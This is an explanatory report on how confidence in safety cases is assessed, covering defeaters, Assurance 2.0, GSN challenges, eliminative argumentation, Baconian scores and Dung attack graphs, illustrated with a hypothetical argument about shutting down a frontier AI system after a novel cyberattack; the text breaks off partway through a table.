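# Confidence in safety cases: defeaters, formal argumentation and calibrated probability

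## What is a safety case, and what does confidence in one mean?

A safety case is an argument that uses evidence to show, step by step, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. It is one type of assurance case, a term that also covers arguments about security and other properties. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", based on evidence, that a system will work as intended in a stated use and setting. Writing and reviewing safety cases is central to safety work in many industries. More recently, researchers have begun to draft them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

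Older methods of assurance had plenty of evidence but no explicit argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces how assurance developed. Engineers first investigated accidents and wrote down practices that would prevent a repeat, which works for building codes but does little to anticipate new kinds of failure. Later guidelines focused on what a developer must achieve. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software good enough. In a safety case, the developer must provide that explanation. A reader can then object to a particular step and ask how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Engineers have proposed many ways to quantify that confidence, but they still disagree about whether any of them works.

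### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. The conclusion of the whole case is the top claim, and the statements offered to support a claim are its subclaims. Evidence is a reference to something people observed or did, such as a test campaign or a design analysis. Argument steps connect claims and evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) divides these steps into evidential steps, which lead from evidence to a claim, and reasoning steps, which lead from subclaims to a parent claim. The paper presents a method of the same name for building and judging such arguments more rigorously than usual.

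Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a software test process is sound. This parent claim has three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test passed) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. All three could be true and the parent claim still false, because something else might undermine the testing. They therefore add a side-claim, a statement of the conditions under which the step from subclaims to parent holds. In this example, the side-claim is that the three subclaims cover every threat to sound testing. It makes the step deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and side-claim are true. Without it, the step is inductive, and the subclaims only suggest that the parent claim is true.

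Logically, a side-claim is one more premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, but keep the distinction because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt. An assessor who has to examine these conditions separately is less likely to accept them without scrutiny.

Two graphical notations are in wide use. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, has a type of node for each term in its name and puts most weight on the written justification attached to each argument node. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. It draws a claim as a "goal" in a rectangle, an argument step as a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence as a "solution" in a circle, with further shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. Rushby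 finds that the two notations differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though GSN users rely more on the overall structure of the diagram. A GSN assumption can be mistaken for a side-claim in Assurance 2.0, but the author deliberately leaves the assumption unsubstantiated, whereas a side-claim needs its own support. Drawing an argument in either notation does not make it true, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns readers of GSN diagrams about this.

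### The shutdown example

This report uses a small argument about switching off an AI system to compare the methods. The argument is adapted from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which expands a published template for a case about cyber misuse, the use of an AI model to mount cyberattacks. Most of that case depends on showing that the model cannot help attackers. Nobody can test this in advance for wholly new kinds of attack, so for those the developer relies on noticing the attack and withdrawing the model quickly.

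| Part | Statement | Hypothetical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | The AI system is offline within seven days of a novel cyberattack | (depends on the method) |
| Detection | Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day | 48% |
| Revision | The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 81% |
| Removal | The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false | 56% |
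| Side-claim | The three activities follow one another without delay | 80% |

One day, five days and one day add up to seven only if no time passes between the steps. If the revised safety case sat unread over a weekend, each subclaim could be true and the system would still be online on day eight. The side-claim rules out such delays. Barrett and colleagues made up the percentages to show how the arithmetic works, and did not base them on measurements or a real developer's shutdown procedure.

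The support for removal is a successful drill of the emergency protocol for taking the system down, together with a side-claim that the drill represents real conditions. (The 56% already combines 80% for what the drill shows with 70% for the side-claim.) Barrett and colleagues record a defeater, which is a reason to doubt some part of the case: people under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the protocol. A drill doesn't create that pressure, because no revenue is at stake.

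One possible reply is that an independent party outside the developer can switch the system off. This reply is invented for illustration, but Barrett and colleagues come close to it when they list an independent authority over shutdown decisions among the changes a developer might make if the defeater proves correct. Someone who gives this reply can accept that the staff would hesitate and argue only that their hesitation no longer keeps the system running. The reply also needs evidence that the outside party has working access to the off switch and is willing to use it within a day.

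### Three readings of a percentage

"Removal: 56%" on an executive's slide could mean that 56 in 100 emergencies end in a timely shutdown, that an assessor is slightly more inclined than not to believe the protocol works, or that the drill scored 56% for its quality as evidence. If it is the rate of timely shutdowns, a developer who faces ten emergencies should expect four or five failures. If it is the assessor's degree of belief, the protocol may work nearly every time or be badly broken, and the assessor cannot tell which.

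A safety claim can include a probability of harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the top claim of a trial safety case for a coding agent is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. This probability describes the system and its surroundings. Many other claims contain no figure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of an "absolute" claim, that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces, and a "marginal" claim, that it is at least as safe as the previous version. None of these claims indicates how confident anyone is that it is true.

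Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability stated in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) define confidence as the assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Doubt is one minus that probability. For example, an assessor can have 60% confidence in the claim that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000. The two probabilities are easiest to confuse when they look alike. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) contrasts being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults with claiming that its reliability is better than 99.9%, and notes that getting from one to the other takes additional work.

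Strength of support is different again, because an assessor may have believed the claim before seeing any evidence. Write P(C) for confidence in a claim C beforehand and P(C | E) for confidence once the evidence E is in. A simple measure of what the evidence contributed is the difference

P(C | E) − P(C).

If confidence stood at 90% before the test and at 91% after it, belief is high and the test did almost nothing. Other measures turn the probabilities round and compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One that Bloomfield and Rushby use, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

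[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)],

which is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence that counts against the claim. They apply it to the test oracle. Suppose the developers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system. That sounds impressive until someone asks whether the requirements have changed since, and learns that they have, a little. The old validation is then silent about the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero. The drill in the shutdown example invites the same question, since staff who would freeze in a real crisis may well pass an exercise.

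Some scores of support are not probabilities in any ordinary sense. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes "Baconian probability", which counts how many of the recorded defeaters the developers have resolved. A score of 3|4 means they have resolved three out of four, not that there is a 75% chance of anything.

Writers on safety cases use "confidence" to mean both belief in a claim and the support an argument gives it. Barrett and colleagues first describe confidence as degree of belief in the top claim, then explain a confidence of zero as no chance that the argument adequately supports that claim. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby also tied confidence to whether the case had delivered the justification it was meant to deliver. A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. If the drill records were forged, the argument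 for Removal would fail, but the developer might still be able to take the system offline in an afternoon. The 2025 definition is more useful here because events can show whether a claim is true, and so whether belief in it was well placed.

### Inside the claim or outside it

Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability internal when it is part of the claims. In the safety cases for some nuclear systems, for example, the top claim states a probability of failure on demand, the claims below it state related figures, and the argument connects them using theories suited to that system. An external probability is an assessor's confidence in an argument whose top claim is unconditional, such as "the system is correct". The percentages in the shutdown example are external. An internal version would need a different parent claim, perhaps that the probability that the system is still online after seven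 days is below 1%.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty. If the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". That 95% is external, meaning that it is a property of the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast. A forecast might itself include a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain, and one could still ask how far to trust it.

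A developer has some choice about whether to express uncertainty in a claim or in the confidence placed in the argument for it. Barrett and colleagues compare a strong claim, that the deployed system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one, that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. Confidence in the strong claim will probably be lower. They treat the overall belief that the system is safe as a function of the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument, but they do not specify the function. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put the uncertainty in the claims when the aim is a well-argued figure for something like reliability. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with chance events such as sensor failures covered in the claims and the assessors' own ignorance reflected in their confidence in the argument.

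Developers can also get the figure indirectly, from a standard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, under DO-178C and the regulations around it, software built to Level A, the strictest level, is considered suitable where the probability of failure on demand must be one in a billion, and Level D software where one in a thousand is enough. Frontier AI has no such standard, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so its developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

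### Why a decision-maker would want calibration

The forecaster in the analogy can check their calibration against a long run of similar statements with known outcomes, which a safety engineer usually lacks. An assessor is well calibrated if about 95% of the claims they hold with 95% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

Barrett and colleagues list several uses for a confidence figure: deciding whether a developer has done enough safety work, comparing one argument with another, and explaining the risk of deployment to others. Comparing two arguments requires only a scale that places the better one higher, but a rule such as "deploy at 95%" requires that claims given 95% confidence be true about 95% of the time. If an assessor's 95% claims are true only 70% of the time, the chance that such a claim is false is 30%, six times what an executive relying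 on it would believe when approving the system. Any weighing of benefit against harm would be off by the same factor.

Leaving numbers out does not avoid the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this confusion contributed to a major strategic failure. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious worries about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold but could not quantify them, while management relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns. A record of how accurate the same source's earlier estimates had been would have given managers some reason to trust these less.

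## How does a safety case record doubts, and does answering them earn confidence?

The Challenger engineers could not put a number on their worries about the O-rings. In a safety case, engineers can record such worries in words, as defeaters, along with what they did about each one. This also guards against confirmation bias, since people who build a case want its top claim to be true and may overlook evidence against it. A defeater stays open until someone refutes it, sustains it (shows that it is correct) or accepts it as a residual doubt, one whose risk is small enough to tolerate. Engineers disagree about how an open defeater should affect the claims above it, and whether the number of answered defeaters is a sensible measure of confidence.

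### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters

The idea of a defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning, in which people may have to give up a well-supported conclusion when they learn more. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to a paper Pollock published in 1987, after earlier work on the subject going back to 1967. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) apply it to safety cases. They write an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, R, S and T are defeaters, and the dots are there because nobody ever has the complete list.

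Pollock described two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. Goodenough and colleagues add undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself, and credit them to the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken.

Their example is the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen." If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, so this defeater rebuts it. If his parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British, which undercuts the argument, though he may have become British later. If Harry was born in London, the evidence is wrong, which undermines the argument even though he may well be British.

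In the shutdown example, the evidence for Removal is a successful drill. It could face all three types:

| Type | Target | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that the developer takes the system offline within a day | A customer runs a copy of the model on servers the developer cannot switch off |
| Undermining | The record of the drill | The timer stopped before the last server went down |
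| Undercutting | The step from the drill to the claim | Staff followed the protocol in the drill but may not do so under commercial pressure |

Only the undercutting defeater comes from Barrett and colleagues. The other two are invented for illustration.

Whether a doubt rebuts or undercuts can depend on how the author writes the argument. The case for Removal has a side-claim that the drill represents real conditions. Commercial pressure is a reason to think this side-claim is false, so it rebuts the side-claim as well as undercutting the step from drill to claim. The terms also vary in meaning. In GSN, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses "rebut" for a challenge that comes with its own supporting argument and "undercut" for one that consists of new facts, whichever part of the case it targets. The group acknowledges that its standard uses these words differently elsewhere and plans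 to fix this in the next version.

### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method around defeaters. They based it on Francis Bacon's principle, proposed in 1620 for scientific theories, that a claim becomes more credible only as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. On this view, a passed test has value only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

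*Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 conference paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, demonstrates the method on a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous. An analyst first asks what would show the claim to be false. Experts reviewing the design might find an ambiguous marking, or the logs might show users misreading a key. The developers have a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no such errors, which seems to answer both doubts.

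The analyst then looks for weaknesses in those answers. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate. The trials may have been too few to expose a problem, and the users or the conditions of use may have been unusual. The analyst keeps breaking each general doubt into more specific ones until they judge that an answer is too obvious to need further support.

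The analyst draws the result as a "confidence map", which shows the claims, the evidence, the defeaters and the rules that connect evidence to claims. The keypad map contains eight defeaters, but only the six most specific count, because answering them also answers the general doubts above them. The developers have answered four of the six, but they still have no evidence that the users and the conditions were typical.

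An analyst applying the method to Removal would have to write out the rule that leads from the drill to the claim: if staff took the system offline within a day in a drill, they will do so in an emergency. The rule could fail under commercial pressure. The developer might answer that doubt with an unannounced drill on a busy day, with real revenue at stake. The analyst would then ask whether the staff had guessed that it was a drill.

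BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. It had based its earlier safety cases on GSN and Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams for calculating with probabilities. The company says that the new approach is "still not quantitative", but that it lets engineers question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and appears to make the case more honest.

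### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

Version 3 of GSN has a "dialectic extension", which lets people add doubts to an existing diagram. Anyone can object to a box or arrow by drawing a dashed arrow to it, called a challenge. The challenge starts from counter-evidence or a counter-claim, which needs its own argument and evidence. When a challenge succeeds, the author puts a large X over its target.

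The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people too easily challenge good evidence when they really object to how the case uses it. In the shutdown example, the drill may have gone exactly as recorded, so the challenge about commercial pressure belongs on the arrow between the drill and Removal. Where several subclaims jointly support one claim, the objector has to challenge the whole step by adding a strategy box and challenging that.

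A challenge can itself be challenged. If someone shows that it is wrong, the author crosses it out and removes the X from its target. In the working group's example process, a challenge defeats its target as soon as it appears in the diagram, and the developers then have to re-establish the target. The group also allows processes in which a new challenge only raises a question for the developers to settle.

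GSN has no fixed rule for how a defeat affects the claims further up the diagram. The working group leaves this to expert judgement and asks authors to write down their reasons. In its example, a claim rests on an argument about the product, an argument about the development process, and evidence from the field. Counter-evidence defeats the field evidence. The experts decide that the claim still stands on the two arguments, but with less strength.

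The same decision would be a mistake in the shutdown example. The system goes offline within seven days only if detection, revision and removal all work, so losing Removal takes away the support for the parent claim. The two situations can look the same in a diagram, with three boxes below a claim and an X on one of them. The flexibility makes sense for arguments with several independent supports, but a reviewer has to rely on the experts to have noticed whether the supports are independent or all required.

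### Assurance 2.0: an open defeater blocks the top claim

Bloomfield and Rushby have a strict, fixed rule. In Assurance 2.0, the developers first build a positive case, which argues for the top claim instead of against the reasons it could be false. They use only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a value, and bringing in evidence. Each step comes with a written justification.

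The developers then look for faults in their own case. Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, treats each step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, which records a doubt about it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer this to having reviewers tick a box when they are satisfied, because a defeater also records why someone was not satisfied. A defeater can start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here", and whoever investigates it makes it more precise and builds an argument for or against it.

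Every claim in the case is true, false or unsupported. A parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, and unsupported otherwise. If a defeater is false, the software ignores it. If the defeater is true or unresolved, the claim it affects becomes unsupported, whatever evidence that claim has.

Suppose a reviewer attaches the worry about commercial pressure to the side-claim that the drill represents real conditions. The side-claim becomes unsupported. So does removal, which depends on the side-claim, and so do the seven-day claim and every claim above it up to the top of the case. The assessor's 70% confidence in the side-claim doesn't change this.

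Bloomfield and colleagues don't mark these claims false, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it fails, as with the forged drill records. Inferring from a failed argument that its conclusion is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

Under this rule, a reviewer's vague note has the same effect as a very strong objection. Bloomfield and colleagues use the rule only to find out which parts of the case are in dispute, not to weigh evidence, where this would be a serious flaw. They expect developers to settle every dispute before the case is finished. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby see no direct use for attack graphs, which are used to work out which arguments survive while the conflicts between them remain.

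#### Refuting a defeater or changing the case

If developers refute a defeater, the original argument stands, and they can keep the exchange as a comment for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If they sustain it, they must change the argument and perhaps the system, then mark the defeater as addressed.

Letting an independent party switch the system off changes the system but doesn't refute the defeater, because the staff may still hesitate. The claim has to change too, since Removal currently requires *the developer* to take the system offline. Under Assurance 2.0, the developers would sustain the defeater, give the outside party access to the off switch, and rewrite the claim and its supporting argument. Reviewers could then raise new defeaters, for example that the outside party's login has expired.

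#### Exact defeaters

An ordinary defeater only casts doubt on a claim. An exact defeater is the claim's negation, so one is true exactly when the other is false. Developers can use an exact defeater for eliminative argumentation within Assurance 2.0. They attach "the system is unsafe" to the claim that the system is safe, then try to refute every reason why it might be unsafe. As of May 2024, Clarissa did not yet support reasoning with false claims in this way.

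Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light. The claim that the light is OK rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring being OK, with a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. An ordinary defeater challenges the side-claim because any of the three parts might work now but fail soon. The developers respond to the suggestion that the bulb will soon wear out with an exact defeater, which claims that the bulb has a long life. Evidence that the bulb is an LED shows that the exact defeater is true and the suggestion is false.

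However, nobody has examined how long the switch and wiring will last, so the defeater on the side-claim remains open and the claim that the light is OK remains unsupported. The developers would then extend the main argument to cover future failures as well as present ones.

### Residual doubts and indefeasible justification

Developers cannot refute every defeater. For example, a system built to survive two faults could always encounter a third. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept such a defeater as a residual doubt if they have assessed its risk, which is the likelihood that it will cause a failure multiplied by the severity of that failure.

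Bloomfield and Rushby grade doubts as significant, minor or negligible. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, and developers must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many of them together might not. For instance, software that checks program code without running it often produces warnings that people have to review, and they may misjudge some. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such warnings might be acceptable but not a hundred. Negligible doubts, such as warnings about coding style, stay below the threshold even in large numbers. A finished case may contain negligible doubts, and minor ones if their combined risk is low enough.

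Some doubts can't be accepted as residual. If a reviewer suspects that a set of subclaims does not establish the parent claim, the developers have to investigate and resolve the doubt. In the shutdown example, commercial pressure would be hard to accept as a residual doubt because it could make staff hesitate, which would leave the system online during the kind of attack the shutdown procedure is for.

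Once developers accept a residual doubt, Clarissa treats it as false, and the claims above it can be true again. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this looks odd, because they gain confidence that a system has no faults by ignoring the remaining doubts about whether it has any. They defend it because the developers have found the risk insignificant. The
defence therefore depends heavily on the risk assessment, and for now they propose that experts judge both the risks and the threshold as best they can. For some doubts, such as whether a human reviewer wrongly dismissed a warning about a bug, this is little more than a guess, because it is very hard to foresee what harm the bug would do.

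The goal of the process is indefeasible justification. A case reaches it when the developers have dealt with all reasonable objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision to deploy. Developers can also use this standard to decide when to stop work on the case. However, they have to judge what information might still turn up, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this judgement can be wrong. It may rest on a hazard analysis, for example, which nobody can declare perfect. An assessor can therefore consider a case indefeasible and still have less than full confidence in it.

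Percentages are secondary in Assurance 2.0. Strictly, assessors calculate confidence only for cases with no open defeaters, though they may make rough estimates earlier to see where a case needs more effort. They don't use these percentages to decide whether a case is acceptable, so a developer can't make up for an open defeater with high confidence elsewhere.

### Is confidence the share of doubts eliminated?

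*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt". If that is right, one might measure confidence by counting the doubts that developers have removed. This is the Baconian probability described earlier. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who extended Bacon's method from 1970 onwards, wrote it as i/n, where i of n doubts have been eliminated.

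In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as i|n, read "i out of n", and warn that it is not a fraction. The keypad claim scores 4|6, which can't be simplified to 2|3 because two doubts remain, and 2|3 would mean only one did. A score of 0|6 would mean that nobody had yet answered any of the doubts, not that the claim was false.

An example in the 2012 report shows how far this measure can diverge from ordinary probability. A program consists of four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One test runs three of the blocks successfully. With one doubt counted per block, the score rises from 0|4 to 3|4. If one block in a thousand contains such an error, the probability that all four blocks are free of them rises only from about 99.6% (0.999⁴) to 99.9%.

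Goodenough and colleagues think the Baconian score gives more insight here because it shows why the test should increase confidence. The score does show what the test accomplished. But someone deciding whether to run the program would want to know that it was very probably fine before anyone tested it, and the score of 0|4 doesn't show that.

One objection is that every doubt counts equally, though some are more likely to be true than others. Goodenough and colleagues raise this themselves, noting that Harry is more likely to have had foreign parents than to have renounced his citizenship. In ordinary probability, ruling out a defeater that had a 1% chance of being true can raise confidence in a claim by at most one percentage point, while ruling out one that had a 30% chance can raise it by up to 30 points. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues were still studying how to allow for such differences.

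The count also depends on how the author divides up the argument. The four-block program has only two paths, and the test covers one of them. An author who argues about paths instead of blocks gets 1|2 from the same test that gave 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should use Baconian probabilities to compare one argument with another.

A developer can exploit this by padding the list. Suppose the developer has dealt with the customer's copy of the model and the faulty timer, but not with commercial pressure, so removal scores 2|3. The developer then adds six trivial defeaters, such as a wrong date on the drill report, and quickly refutes them all. The score is now 8|9, but the staff are no more likely to switch the system off. If an honest team has answered all three of its defeaters and then finds a fourth, its score falls from 3|3 to 3|4, although it now understands its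 system better.

Further evidence against a doubt also doesn't raise the count once that doubt has been eliminated. Suppose the doubt is that the system would fail more than once in 15,000 tests. Passing 15,000 tests eliminates the doubt, so another 15,000 successes don't change the score, whereas an ordinary probability estimate would normally keep improving.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that they never offered i|n as the probability that a claim is true, and that it has "little or nothing to do with" that probability. They don't find the total very interesting, and think readers should look at the remaining doubts and decide whether they are worth more effort. If a decision-maker wants a probability, the developers can put it into the claim, for example that the system is safe with 99.99% probability, and then list the doubts about that claim.

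This reply answers the objection that 9|10 is not a probability of 0.9. But it also means that an executive can't use the score in a rule such as "deploy at 95%", or even to choose between two safety cases. If the probability is put into the claim, the executive still needs to know how likely that claim is to be true, which i|n does not measure. The reply is also in tension with Goodenough and colleagues' definition of confidence as belief in the truth of a claim, because belief ought to depend on how plausible each doubt was to begin with. Answering a defeater does earn confidence, but the amount depends on how likely the defeater was to be true and how much it would have mattered. An assessor can judge this better from a list of open defeaters than from i|n, which only counts how many have been answered.

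### Who looks for defeaters, and how well?

All three methods deal only with defeaters that someone has thought of. An assessor who thinks there is a 10% chance that an unlisted flaw makes a claim false can't consistently have more than 90% confidence in it, even if the developers have refuted every defeater on the list. Goodenough and colleagues find that most people are disturbed when they first realise that the list of doubts could always be longer. They answer that engineers have to stop somewhere under any method, and that their method at least lets a reviewer see where the engineers stopped. Positive arguments have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument that works through a list of hazards shows only that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

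The developers are usually the first to look for defeaters, because they know the system best, but they may share its blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby want outside assessors to raise their own defeaters instead of just inspecting the case and signing it off. If the developers' answer doesn't convince the assessors, each side can build an argument about the defeater and attach it to the case. The assessors finish by writing a "sentencing statement" confirming that they have explored doubts and identified what evidence could prove the case wrong.

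Checklists can make the search more systematic. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common forms of argument, each with "critical questions" about its usual weak points. An argument from expert opinion has six, including how credible the expert is. Bloomfield and Rushby liken these questions to ready-made defeaters, and note that Yuan and Kelly have applied them to assurance. Goodenough and colleagues list typical defeaters for test results: the method of judging success was wrong, the results belong to an earlier version of the system, or the test did not run the code it was supposed to run. The second could apply to the shutdown drill, since the developer may have moved the model to new servers since then. But a checklist mostly contains mistakes people have seen before, so it helps less with what Bloomfield and Rushby, borrowing from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, call "unknown knowns",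 assumptions people make without being aware of them.

#### Language models that propose defeaters

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of a method in which a language model reads a safety case and suggests defeaters for engineers to review. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 of the model's suggestions. In the other, eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases.

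Viger wanted defeaters that state what is wrong, where in the case the problem lies and why it matters. "There might be an unconsidered factor somewhere" would be useless. A better defeater, for a car's adaptive cruise control, is that the test objectives do not cover incorrect sensor readings. About 52% of the model's suggestions were concrete on all three points, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases. They found the suggestions easy to review and especially useful as a check after their own first pass. The people and the model also produced different defeaters, with about 23% of those in the practitioner study coming only from the people and about 30% only from the model.

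These results are encouraging for a cheap second opinion, even though the practitioners used only about a third of the suggestions. They don't show how complete the resulting lists were. An engineer may adopt a defeater because it is sensible, even if it doesn't point to a real flaw, and the people and the model may both have missed the same problem. Researchers could measure completeness by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the people and the model each find. The models date from May 2025 at the latest, and newer ones may well do better.

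Viger argues that the model's mistakes are fairly harmless when it suggests defeaters. A made-up defeater creates false doubt, which leads to too much caution, while made-up evidence would create false confidence. This holds for each suggestion that an engineer reviews, but a long list of suggestions could still create false confidence if people took its length as a sign of a thorough search, or if a developer used the easy ones to raise a Baconian score.

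#### Defeater Cards

Even a good defeater is much less useful if later reviewers can't tell where it came from or why someone dismissed it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording this. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation. The card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, and how the developers are dealing with it. It also records the assumptions behind the defeater, the limits of any fix and the risk that remains.

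One of the two case studies by Gohar and colleagues concerns a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable, because one sensor could make up for another. While filling in the card, they noted that combining badly calibrated sensors can instead make their errors worse. The card also records that their proposed fix does not work on every type of drone. The other case study concerns a program encoded in DNA molecules, and they have published twelve more cards drawn from seven safety-critical systems.

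Filling in the form can also make people think harder about a defeater. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." For the worry about commercial pressure, the developer would have to write on the card what sort of emergency might make staff hesitate, who believes they would hesitate, and what should prompt another look, such as a change of management or a large new customer.

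A complete set of cards does not show that developers searched completely for defeaters. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out or misclassify serious defeaters and fill the record with unimportant ones to make a case look robust. Reviewers can check the reason a card requires for dismissing a defeater, but they cannot check a defeater that was never recorded. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run user studies, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more missing defeaters.

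## What does a Dung attack graph compute, and how well does it fit a safety case?

Once a safety case contains defeaters, replies to them and doubts about the replies, someone has to work out which claims still stand. GSN leaves this to experts, while in Assurance 2.0 an open defeater suspends every claim that depends on its target. Formal argumentation, a field of AI research, instead calculates the answer from a list of which arguments attack which. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the theory behind most of this work, which formalises the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, calls the theory the generally accepted formal foundation of the field.

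### Arguments, attacks and extensions

An attack graph is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. A pair (x, y) in R means that x attacks y. People decide what the arguments are and which ones conflict before the calculation starts. The calculation then uses only the graph, not the content of the arguments.

Dung's definitions build on one another. Let S be any set of arguments from A.

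- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

An admissible set is a set of arguments that someone could defend in a debate without contradicting themselves or leaving any objection unanswered. The empty set is always admissible because it contains no arguments to defend.

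The characteristic function F takes a set S and returns all the arguments that S defends:

F(S) = {x in A : S defends x}.

An extension is a set of arguments that a person can accept together, and there are several rules for picking one. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, one can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but some graphs have no stable extension.

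### Reinstatement in the shutdown example

Let a be the argument for Removal, that the developer's drill succeeded and so the developer will take the system offline within a day. Let b be the defeater that staff may hesitate under commercial pressure, and let c be the reply that an independent party can switch the system off. Suppose b attacks a and c attacks b.

The empty set contains no attackers, so it defends only those arguments that nothing attacks. Here that means c. Since c attacks b, the set {c} defends a, and after that there is nothing more to add:

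F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {a, c}

F({a, c}) = {a, c}

The grounded extension is {a, c}. Without c, nothing attacks b, so F(∅) = {b} and F({b}) = {b}. The grounded extension is then {b}, and the argument for Removal fails.

The return of a when c arrives is called reinstatement. Carbogim, Robertson and Lee (2000), in *Argument-based applications to knowledge engineering*, conclude that nobody can judge two conflicting arguments by looking only at those two, because a third may defeat the winner. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more.

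### Where the extensions differ

In both versions of the example, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung proved that this is true of every graph without an endless chain of attacks, which for a finite graph means every graph without a cycle. A finite graph without cycles always has an argument that nothing attacks. That argument must be accepted, and everything it attacks must be rejected. If we delete all of these, the remaining graph still has no cycles, so we can repeat the step until no arguments are left.

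Now suppose people disagree about whether the outside party has access to the off switch. The reply c relies on a successful login last month. A new argument, d, is that the outside party has no access because it is missing from the hosting company's current access list. The two arguments contradict each other, so each attacks the other.

| Extension | Before d | After d |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {a, c} | ∅ |
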